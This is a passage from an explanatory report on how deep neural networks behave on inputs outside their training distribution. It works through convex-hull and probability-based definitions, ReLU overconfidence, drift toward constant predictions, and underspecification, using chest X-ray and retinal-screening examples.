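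Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, reports that test images also fall outside the hull in a space of 64 learned features. He argues from results about polynomials that a model with enough parameters can behave in infinitely many ways outside the hull while behaving almost identically inside it. This supports the third premise less than it may seem to, because most ordinary test images are also outside the hull and good networks classify them correctly. Being outside the hull therefore isn't enough to make a network fail on an image. Yousefzadeh attributes networks' useful behaviour there to the way they are trained.

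If extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, deep networks extrapolate successfully all the time, and Elton's claim that they cannot is false. But it would be unfair to reject his argument on that basis, because he needs a boundary that ordinary new patients don't cross.

### Local fitting in fewer dimensions

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that Balestriero and colleagues measured the convex hull in the wrong space. Images have many pixels but may vary in far fewer ways, and a network may use only some of those.

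Whether a point is inside the hull of the training data depends on the coordinates used. Take two training points on a circle of radius 1, at angles of 0° and 90°, and a new point at 45°. If the angle is the only coordinate, the new point is halfway between the training points and inside their hull. In x and y coordinates, the training points are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the straight line between them. The new point, at about (0.71, 0.71), is outside it. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that even when data lies on a single curve, it can take an enormous sample for new points to fall inside the hull if the curve winds through many dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot responds by measuring position along the curve.

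He trained networks on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each network represented an image as 128 numbers just before its final decision. A second network, called an autoencoder, compressed those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and approximately reconstructed the original 128 from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the original network's accuracy. In spaces with so few dimensions, almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

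When each image was described by 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the hull with distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted mistakes better. Images far from any training example were misclassified more often, even if they were inside the hull, and images just outside it were usually classified correctly. He concludes that these networks generalise locally.

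This gives the third premise a more workable boundary, but it doesn't rescue the premise as Elton uses it, for several reasons:

- All the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The result shows which familiar images are harder, not what happens with a new kind of image.
- Accuracy fell gradually with distance. Less reliable guidance is not the same as no guidance.
- Local fitting isn't the only possible cause. A badly written digit is far from the other digits and would also be hard for a model with a general rule.
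- The network itself determines the distances. If it squeezes an unfamiliar film into the same few numbers as a familiar one, the film will look close to the training data however strange it is.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to radiology. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), a study of ordinary photographs, calls the idea that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface "controversial". The paper also gives the case for it, which is that small changes in contrast or brightness lead from one image to many similar ones, and randomly chosen pixels almost never form a meaningful picture.

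In *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022) estimated the number of intrinsic dimensions in seven collections of medical images. They measured how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance, which happens faster in a space of more dimensions. They estimated 20 dimensions for CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, compared with 43 for ImageNet. These are dimensions of the images, so they can't be compared directly with the four to eight that Bonnasse-Gahot found inside his networks.

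Konz and colleagues found that networks trained on 500 to 2,000 images did worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays than at classifying ImageNet photographs. X-rays have fewer dimensions, which might suggest that local fitting should work well on them, but the differences that matter for a diagnosis may be harder to learn.

### A boundary based on probability

The alternative is to ask how often the training population would produce an image like the new one. This needs some care, because any exact pattern of a million pixels is vanishingly improbable, including the next ordinary patient's. The question only makes sense for a property that many images could share, such as "the patient is under ten" or "the film is upside down". An image is out-of-distribution if it has a relevant property *A* for which

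$$P_{\text{train}}(A)<\varepsilon$$

where ε is a small number, say 1 in 10,000. Someone has to choose both the properties and ε, preferably before looking at the new image, since almost any film is unusual in some way.

The hull and the probability definition can give opposite answers about the same point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) includes a drawing in which all the training points lie on a circle. Any new point on the circle is outside their hull unless it coincides with one of them, but it is typical of the population they came from. The centre of the circle can easily be inside the hull, even though the population never produces a point there.

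The idea of a hull is more useful when applied to whole hospitals. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* treats each source of data as a probability distribution over images and labels. Suppose a model makes errors on 4% of patients at hospital A and 8% at hospital B. If a third hospital's patients are an even mixture of those two populations, with images and labels made in the same ways, the expected error there is 6%. In general,

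$$R_{\text{new}}=\sum_e \lambda_e R_e$$

where $R_e$ is the error rate at hospital *e* and $\lambda_e$ is that hospital's share of the mixture. The new error rate can't exceed the worst of the old ones. If the third hospital has a machine that neither A nor B has, this guarantee disappears, and any prediction of the model's accuracy there needs an assumption about what the new machine changes.

### Four chest X-rays

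Imagine a network trained on upright chest X-rays of adults, all taken on one machine. Four new films arrive.

| New film | Outside the hull of the training pixels? | Out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Next adult patient, same machine | Almost certainly | Normally not |
| Adult patient, new machine | Almost certainly | Depends on the machine |
| Child | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Upside-down film of an adult | Almost certainly | Yes |

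The hull definition doesn't distinguish the next patient's film from the upside-down one, but the probability definition does. Under the probability definition, the status of a film from the new machine depends on how the machine renders images. If the contrast, sharpness and noise match those of the old machine's images, the film isn't unusual. If the new machine sharpens edges in a way the old one never did, the film is out-of-distribution, even if a doctor would hardly notice the difference.

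The upside-down film is the reverse case, because the change is obvious but a doctor can turn the film round. The film would be within the training distribution if the developers had turned some of the training films upside down.

The child's film is more difficult because the heart and lungs are smaller and some shadows mean something different. In a baby, a wide shadow above the heart is often the thymus, a normal gland that shrinks with age, but a similar shadow in an adult can be a tumour. A rule that works perfectly for adults could be wrong for a baby, and nothing in the training films would correct it.

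### When the diagnosis changes too

Using a different imaging machine or changing the image's orientation does not change the patient's disease. The correct answer is still one the network learned to give, and a sufficiently general rule would still produce it, so a failure is evidence that the network had not learned such a rule.

A new disease, such as one caused by a pandemic virus, is a different problem. If the network can answer only "healthy", "bacterial pneumonia" or "tuberculosis", it has no correct answer for patients with the new disease. Even a network with an excellent general rule for recognising bacterial pneumonia would fail on these patients, so the failure is not evidence for or against the third premise.

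The virus may leave the same marks on the lungs as bacterial pneumonia. The image is then quite probable under the training distribution, so it is not an out-of-distribution input even though the distribution has shifted.

The rest of this report uses "outside the training distribution" in the probability-based sense and names the convex hull wherever it is relevant. With this meaning, the third premise is about films like the child's and the upside-down one, so a film of the next adult on the same machine is no longer a counterexample to it.

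## What a network outputs on unfamiliar images

According to Elton's third premise, a local fit gives no guidance on images like the child's X-ray or the upside-down one. That could mean that the network's output is wrong, or that nobody can predict what kind of output it will give. These are separate problems, since an output can be both wrong and predictable. For example, a thermometer whose scale ends at 42 °C gives a wrong but predictable reading for a patient at 43 °C.

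As with the nine points on the parabola, training data often can't determine the right output. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine of *x* with a polynomial that approximates it using powers up to *x*⁹. Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the noise in the labels is much larger than the difference within the training range, no test on data from that range can show which formula produced the labels.

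The form of the output is easier to predict, because it depends largely on how developers build and train the network. But networks become extremely confident on strange inputs in one line of research, and fall back on a fixed and fairly cautious answer in another.

### Straight lines far from the data

Many image networks are built from ReLU units (short for "rectified linear unit"). A unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, together with a constant called a bias. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero if it isn't. Two such units are enough to show what happens far from the data:

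$$f(x)=\max(0,x)+2\max(0,x-1)$$

Below 0, both units are off and the output is flat. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the slope is 1. Above 1, both are on and the slope stays at 3 however large *x* becomes, because neither unit switches again.

Larger networks work the same way. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single formula, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*, whose graph is straight. The switching points divide the space of possible images into regions, each with its own *V* and *a*. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a straight path outwards from the origin, where every pixel is zero, eventually enters a region and never leaves it. This is because the number of regions is finite and each region is convex, so a straight path can't return to one it has left.

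This only shows that the output eventually becomes straight, possibly very far from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it usually happens close to the data. They proved that in a two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width, trained with squared error, the slope along any direction settles to a constant, with the remaining difference shrinking in proportion to 1/*t* at distance *t*. They also fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary networks outside the training range, and R² was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

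Linear extrapolation is correct if the true relation is also linear. Xu and colleagues' networks extrapolated linear relations well when the training examples covered every direction from the origin, but they failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

The shape of a network's extrapolation depends on the type of unit it uses. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on *y* = *x*² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that leaves this range with the correct slope continues as roughly 6*x* − 9, which gives 27 at *x* = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose individual outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in transformers, grew without limit on both sides.

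*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) argues that sigmoid networks already approach a constant near the border of the training range. Rocha and colleagues' network doesn't fit that description well, because it levelled off above 18, while the true value at the border is 9.

None of these networks followed the parabola, but someone who knew the type of unit they used could have predicted the general shape of the failure. The exact slope is harder to predict and may differ between equally accurate networks. The error is also not always large just outside the data. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a study of regression problems in science, notes that trained networks often do well much further from their examples than pessimistic guarantees imply.

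### From straight lines to near-certainty

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on *d*, the amount by which its logit exceeds the other:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose that, far from the training data, the logit for "pneumonia" exceeds the logit for "healthy" by 0.5*t*, where *t* is the distance along a straight path. At *t* = 2 the difference is 1 and the model's confidence in pneumonia is 73%. At *t* = 10 it is 99.3%, and at *t* = 20 it is 99.995%. The model's confidence approaches 100% as the input becomes less like anything in the training data.

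Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction and with any number of classes, as long as no two logits have exactly the same slopes. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant, but this can't prevent the effect. In the example, dividing by 2 only moves the point where confidence reaches 99.995% from *t* = 20 to *t* = 40.

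The result applies to ReLU networks, not to all classifiers. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network built from Gaussian functions gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from its training examples, much as the kernel fit to the parabola returned to zero.

Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. An X-ray stored with brightness values from 0 to 1, for example, can't contain a value of 20. To try to get the same effect with valid images, the researchers started with images of random pixels and multiplied each one until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. Then they cut the values back to the valid range. Across four networks, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still produced more than 95% confidence.

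The team had scaled these images until the network became confident, so they are not typical of what a hospital would feed to a network. The team's tests on unrelated photographs and unscaled noise are more informative. The table shows the average confidence in whichever class scored highest.

| Network trained on | New images of the same kind | Unrelated photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 49% | 46% |
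| House numbers | 98% | 73% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 80% | 83% |

The unrelated photographs are CIFAR-10 images for the first two networks (in greyscale for the first) and house numbers for the third. Each network has ten classes, so spreading the probability evenly would give each class 10%. The networks were much too confident on these photographs, but less confident than on familiar images. The theorem predicts the reverse for inputs scaled without limit.

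Hein and colleagues reduced the confidence further by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident outputs on and around them. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like those in CIFAR-10, was still 76%.

### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, think the drop in confidence is part of a wider pattern. They propose that as images become less like the training data, a network's predictions move towards the optimal constant solution. This is the single prediction that gives the lowest training loss if the network ignores the image:

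$$c^*=\arg\min_c\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(c,y_i)$$

where *c* is the constant prediction and $\ell$ is the loss.

What this constant looks like depends on the loss. With squared error, it is the average label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data. For example, if a share π of the training patients have the disease and the network gives everyone the same probability *p*, the average loss is

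$$-\pi\ln p-(1-\pi)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = π. A third loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, makes the network predict both a value and its uncertainty. The constant is then the average label, with an uncertainty as wide as the spread of all the labels.

A network can level off without reverting to this constant. In Rocha and colleagues' parabola example, the optimal constant solution under squared error is about 3, the average of *x*² between −3 and 3, but the sigmoid network levelled off at 20 or more.

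Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets with the three losses, repeating each training run five times. They trained some networks on clean photographs and tested them on blurred or noisy ones. They trained others on photographs of objects and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained another network on pictures of skin lesions and tested it on pictures of patients from other countries.

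To measure how much a new dataset differed from the training data, the researchers trained a second, simple model to distinguish the two sets of images, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet. The dataset's score was the average probability this model gave that the new images came from the new dataset. A score of 0.5 means the model couldn't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The researchers then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution. The predictions were generally closer to that solution for datasets with higher scores.

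Kang and colleagues point out a weakness in the score. If a network is trained on X-rays of men and women and then given only X-rays of women, the discriminator may easily distinguish the two datasets, even though the training data included plenty of women and the network should do well. The score also describes whole datasets, so a radiologist can't use it to judge whether a particular film is unusual.

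The experiments also varied less than one might expect from the number of datasets. The skin-lesion data were the only medical ones, and that network predicted a continuous quantity, not a diagnosis. All the image networks were convolutional. The only transformer was a language model applied to Amazon reviews, and its test set contained only reviews it had misclassified. The team chose these reviews to make the shift larger, but models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone may have produced part of the drift.

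### Why the features shrink

Kang and colleagues also examined the layers of networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10. Each layer multiplies the features computed so far by a matrix of weights and adds biases. During training, the weights come to respond most strongly to the few directions in which the training images' features vary. An unfamiliar image's features point partly in other directions, to which the weights respond less, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When the team replaced the features near the end of a network with zeros, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

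In a made-up example, a network's final layer receives three features, *A*, *B* and *C*, and computes the logit for disease as 3*A* − 3*B* − 2.94. *A* is high in diseased patients and *B* is high in healthy ones. *C* has zero weight because it never varied in training. When all three features are zero, the bias of −2.94 gives a 5% probability of disease.

| Image | *A* | *B* | *C* | Logit | Probability of disease |
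|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, diseased | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.06 | 96% |
| Familiar, healthy | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5.94 | 0.3% |
| Strange | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | −2.64 | 7% |

The strange image has features as large as those of the diseased image, but nearly all of their size is in *C*, which has no effect on the layer's output. That output is therefore mostly the bias.

The team found similar trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet. They also proved for a simplified type of ReLU network that only a narrow set of features can produce a large output. In their theory, the bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it may not match the class shares of the whole training set.

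Kang and colleagues describe two cases in which predictions didn't drift towards the constant. Adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool the network, produced larger features than normal digits and pushed the predictions further from the constant. The other case was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, moved them away. The network estimated higher ages as the noise increased. The team suspects that it had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles.

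The noise example is worrying for medicine because many signs of disease are also small spots or changes in texture. A network that has learned to detect tiny bright deposits might find them all over a noisy image. This is a guess, but the age network shows that a common kind of corruption can resemble the feature a network relies on.

### How both results can be true

Hein's theorem is about inputs scaled up without limit, while Kang's experiments mostly concern realistic changes to images whose pixels stay within a fixed range. The made-up layer can show both behaviors. Multiplying the strange image's features by 20, as scaling the input would do in a ReLU network with no earlier biases, brings *A* to 2 and *C* to 40. This makes the small remaining signal large again, so the logit is now 3.06 and the probability of disease is 96%, the same as for the diseased patient.

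The clipped noise was within the valid pixel range and still produced near-certainty, so out-of-range pixels can't be the whole explanation. The network's confidence seems to depend on how strongly an unfamiliar image activates the features it uses. Blur tends to weaken that activation, while adversarial changes strengthen it and certain kinds of noise can do so by accident.

Rocha and colleagues suggest two further reasons why some networks converge instead of diverging. One is that softmax probabilities can't exceed 100%. This rules out an infinite output but doesn't reconcile the two results, because Hein's theorem is about overconfidence in those same probabilities. The other is normalisation, which many modern networks use to keep their internal numbers at a steady size.

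Layer normalisation takes a layer's numbers, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 20, 40 and 60, so scaling the numbers doesn't change the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. They also proved that without such a layer, the output grows without limit for some training sets.

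Ziomek and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to estimate a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, R² was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it, although the networks did about equally well on small proteins. They stress that a bounded output can still be wrong. Layer normalisation doesn't seem necessary for the drift, because Kang and colleagues found that features shrank in networks with and without it.

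More recent work suggests that confidence doesn't always follow either pattern. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) asked models that handle both pictures and text, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V, to state their confidence in words or numbers. On easy questions about increasingly corrupted pictures, accuracy fell slightly while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. The study used older models and ordinary pictures, and stated confidence isn't the same as a softmax probability.

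*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether small changes to an image alter a model's answer, and whether this helps identify mistakes that softmax confidence misses. It used both ordinary and medical images. The check helped, for example, when noise was added to ordinary photographs, and it helped more where the model was more overconfident. So noise can leave a classifier overconfident even without adversarial tampering.

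### An unreadable image can pass as healthy

Even if a network drifts towards the optimal constant solution, that may not be safe. The following example is inferred from Kang's results, not measured in a clinic.

Suppose 5% of the patients in the training data had a disease, and a hospital flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The network then receives an image too blurred for anyone to read. If its output reverts fully to the constant, which here is the average risk in the training data, it reports a risk of about 5%. The hospital doesn't flag the patient, which is the same result a healthy image would get.

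The 5% may be correct as a probability. If the disease is equally common among patients with unreadable images, 50 out of 1,000 such patients have it, as the network predicts. Even then, it is a mistake to treat a lack of information as a reason not to look further. But if the hospital serves a population in which 20% have the disease, 200 of the 1,000 have it, while the network still outputs 5%.

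The direction of the error depends on the training data. Developers often add extra diseased cases, or give them more weight in the loss, because the disease is rare. If diseased and healthy patients count equally in training, the constant is 50%. The same hospital would then flag every unreadable image, which is safer but could produce many false alarms. If the bias depends mostly on difficult training cases, as in Kang's theory, the network may also fall back on a risk higher than 5%, because diseased patients may make up far more than 5% of those cases.

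The same outcome can occur in screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a classifier that can return a negative result when the retina is barely visible, although it returns a positive one if it detects a single haemorrhage in a poor image. The negative result needn't come from a drift towards a constant, since a network that detects signs of damage will also find none when the image doesn't show the retina. The system has a second network to check whether at least 80% of the retina is visible.

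Such checks don't always work. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade, but the software rejected only four. It rejected none of the 21 ungradable eyes with cataracts, which cloud the view of the retina. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* tested 21 programs on images from 156 patients, and only five ever reported that an image was ungradable. These figures show that software often grades images that it perhaps shouldn't, but they don't show how many of those patients it wrongly called healthy.

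A low probability is also ambiguous when a network gives separate probabilities for many diseases. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* presents a chest X-ray system with 15 outputs. One of its four warning scores flags an image if the highest of the 15 probabilities is low, because someone may have uploaded a limb X-ray by mistake. But a healthy chest should also give low probabilities for every disease, so this score alone can't reliably distinguish a healthy chest from a limb.

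Developers can choose a loss that makes the constant output a safer answer. Kang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by scoring a correct class as +1, a wrong class as −4 and a refusal to answer as 0. They trained a network to predict these rewards and chose the option with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, picking a class without looking at the image earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A refusal earns 0, so a network that reverts to predicting the average rewards refuses to answer.

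On four collections of ordinary photographs, this network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never abstained. It also received more reward than the classifier on unfamiliar images and about the same on familiar ones. But its abstention depends on the drift, so an image that strongly activates the wrong features, as the noisy faces seem to have done, could still get a confident answer.

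## Equal test scores and different behaviour elsewhere

Knowing how developers built a network helps to predict the general form of its output on unfamiliar images, but a hospital can't use that knowledge to predict how accurate a particular network will be. Two networks with the same design, training images and test score can behave differently after a distribution shift. A model is unpredictable in this sense if people can't work out from its test score how it will behave after the shift.

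### Many models with one score

Suppose a model estimates the size of a lesion from two image features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and *x*₁ is exactly twice *x*₂ in every patient at the training hospital. If the correct size is 5*x*₂, it is also 2.5*x*₁, so both formulas are right for every training and test patient, and no test on images from this scanner can show which formula to prefer. If the hospital then buys a scanner that doubles *x*₂ and leaves *x*₁ unchanged, 2.5*x*₁ is still right, but 5*x*₂ gives twice the true size.

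D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models form a near-optimal set, which one can write as

$$\mathcal F^*=\Big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ R_P(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}R_P(g)+\varepsilon\Big\}$$

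where $\mathcal F$ contains every model the design allows, $R_P(f)$ is the expected loss of model *f* on the training distribution *P*, and ε is a small tolerance. Training returns one member of the set. Arbitrary choices can decide which one, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Some researchers call $\mathcal F^*$ a Rashomon set. Elton cites the effect to argue that equally accurate models can work very differently inside. D'Amour's team studied how those differences affect a model's performance on data from elsewhere.

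Underspecification differs from cases in which the training data makes a misleading cue, or shortcut, useful for prediction. If the best possible test score requires the cue, every well-trained model will rely on it, and retraining won't help. In an underspecified problem, some models with near-optimal test scores lack the defect, and retraining may produce one of them. Underspecification therefore appears as a spread in performance between identically trained models outside the training distribution, rather than a drop that they all share.

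### A small shift that triples one model's error

D'Amour and colleagues analysed the effect mathematically in a simple network with one hidden layer:

$$f_W(x)=\theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx)$$

The weights *W* are random and fixed, σ is the ReLU, and training adjusts only the output weights θ. The true relation between inputs and labels is linear. When there are more hidden units than training examples, the analysis uses the minimum-norm exact fit, as in the earlier linear example.

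If we train two networks on the same data, each with its own random draw of *W*, their errors on the training distribution become indistinguishable as the numbers of examples, units and input dimensions grow in fixed proportion. But their predictions still differ almost as much as two models with that error can.

The team then used one network's random weights to choose a small vector $x_0$, which they added to every test input. The targeted network's error roughly tripled, while the error of an independently drawn network hardly changed. Every network of this kind is vulnerable to shifts in some direction, but that direction depends on the random draw, and the ordinary test error doesn't reveal it.

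This is a worst case, because scanners are not designed to exploit a particular network's weights. The result shows that models with equal test scores can make very different errors after a small shift, but not how often an ordinary change of equipment would expose the difference.

### Photographs, retinas and skin

To test more natural shifts, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. They tested every copy on corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

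| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation made the spread in accuracy between the ResNet-50 copies more than 20 times as large, and accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't clearly predict which copies would do best on pixelated ones. But most of the loss was common to all the copies. Average accuracy fell by 56 percentage points, and a favourable random seed typically recovered only a few of those points. Underspecification explains why the copies differed here, but it doesn't explain the large drop they shared.

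Models with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, even though their accuracies on ObjectNet were very close. They disagreed on 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

Ten networks intended for clinics were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy using retinal photographs from the United States and India. All ten started from the same ImageNet-trained network and differed only in the random seed used when training on the retinal photographs. The ordinary test set had 3,712 images, and another 287 came from a fifth type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and a difference in spread that large would be unlikely by chance (one-sided *p* = 0.007).

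The team also compared the calibration of two of the ten networks. Their calibration curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the fifth, which was new. A stated risk of 30% could therefore correspond to different real frequencies of disease depending on which network a clinic received, and tests on the familiar cameras wouldn't have shown this. The comparison covers only two networks and one new camera type, so it shows that such a divergence can happen but not how common it is.

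The dermatology evidence is weaker. Ten networks that classify skin conditions again differed only in their random seed. The team compared their accuracy within groups of patients on the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades skin from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. Accuracy varied more between networks for types II and IV than for the whole test set. To check whether the small size of the groups alone could explain this, the team repeatedly shuffled the skin types among the test cases and remeasured the spread.

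| Skin type | Test cases | Chance of a spread at least this large after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 29% |
| III | 2,619 | 54% |
| IV | 798 | 3% |
| V | 109 | 42% |

Only type IV stands out. If the four tests were independent, at least one would give a result this extreme by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

### Brain scans and the random start

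Elton illustrates the Rashomon effect with a study of Alzheimer's disease by Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*. The team trained networks to distinguish patients from healthy people using maps of grey matter, the brain tissue that shrinks in the disease. They then froze each network and searched for a mask, a small set of places where restoring the lost grey matter would make the network classify a patient as healthy. The mask shows which shrunken regions the network's diagnosis depends on.

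The similarity between masks was scored across 120 brain regions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern. Masks from networks trained on different parts of the data had an average similarity of 0.65, and masks from networks that differed only in their random start averaged 0.69. Masks made by the same network from different scans of the same patient had a similarity of 0.94. Changing the random start therefore affected the masks about as much as changing the training data did.

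The team also used each network's mask to fill in the regions of the scans that mattered to that network, then gave the altered scans to another network. This left the other networks mostly unaffected. When the two networks were reruns with different random starts, the second still gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 82%.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues report accuracy only for the five networks trained on different parts of the data, although Elton writes that the networks were equally accurate. The five had balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 86–90% on held-out patients. Their masks were also more alike than Elton's summary suggests. In all five, the most heavily masked regions included a hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus, which the disease is known to damage.

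Networks with different masks could still perform similarly elsewhere. On patients from an Australian study, four of the five networks had balanced accuracies of 91–92%. The fifth scored 85%, although it had been second best on the original held-out patients. The Australian data included only 76 people with Alzheimer's, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

### When the test score is a good guide

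In much larger comparisons on ordinary images, a better test score often does predict better performance after a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on shifted ones. On a new test set collected much as CIFAR-10 was, the points lay almost exactly on a line, with an R² of 0.997 across 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region, R² was 0.984.

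The lines appear after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve. In the simple theory that the team offers for them,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after the shift})\approx k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before the shift})$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and *k* depends on the shift. If *k* is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy before the shift has about 82% after it, and a model with 98% has about 92%. The shift costs accuracy, but the test score predicts how much.

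The theory assumes that the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the model. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction rarely coincides with one in which a particular model is weak. The random-feature result doesn't conflict with the theory because it drops this assumption and chooses the shift to target one network. The seed experiments on ImageNet don't conflict with the trend either, because the copies differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point in ordinary accuracy, too little for the trend to show.

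Miller and colleagues also found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, the clearest example of local fitting, lie on the same line as deep networks. If local fitting were especially harmful under these shifts, those classifiers should have fallen below it.

Similar evidence comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), though it concerns producing images rather than diagnosing from them. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared methods that reconstruct a full image from an incomplete, and therefore faster, scan. They tested how the methods handled a shift from one collection of knee scans to another, and from brain scans to knee scans. The best method before the shift was typically also the best after it. Older methods that don't learn from training images lost about as much quality as trained networks, because their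 settings had been tuned on the original kind of scan, so fitting training examples can't be the only reason for such losses.

### Where the trend breaks

The best-known medical exception is Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Miller's models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

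Noise can also weaken the trend. When the team added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, R² was only 0.44. When the noise varied across the image in the same way as the photographs, R² was 0.93. The statistical pattern of the noise therefore affects how well a test score predicts accuracy on noisy images.

A higher test score can even go with worse performance elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained their final layers with different seeds for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the retrained models that were slightly more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The pattern disappeared when the team pooled the models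 from all ten networks and kept only those retrained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relationships, to some extent, in four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues use the term misspecification for cases where training for the best score on familiar images worsens performance on new ones. Early stopping based on validation scores may therefore discard a version of the model that would have done better at another hospital.

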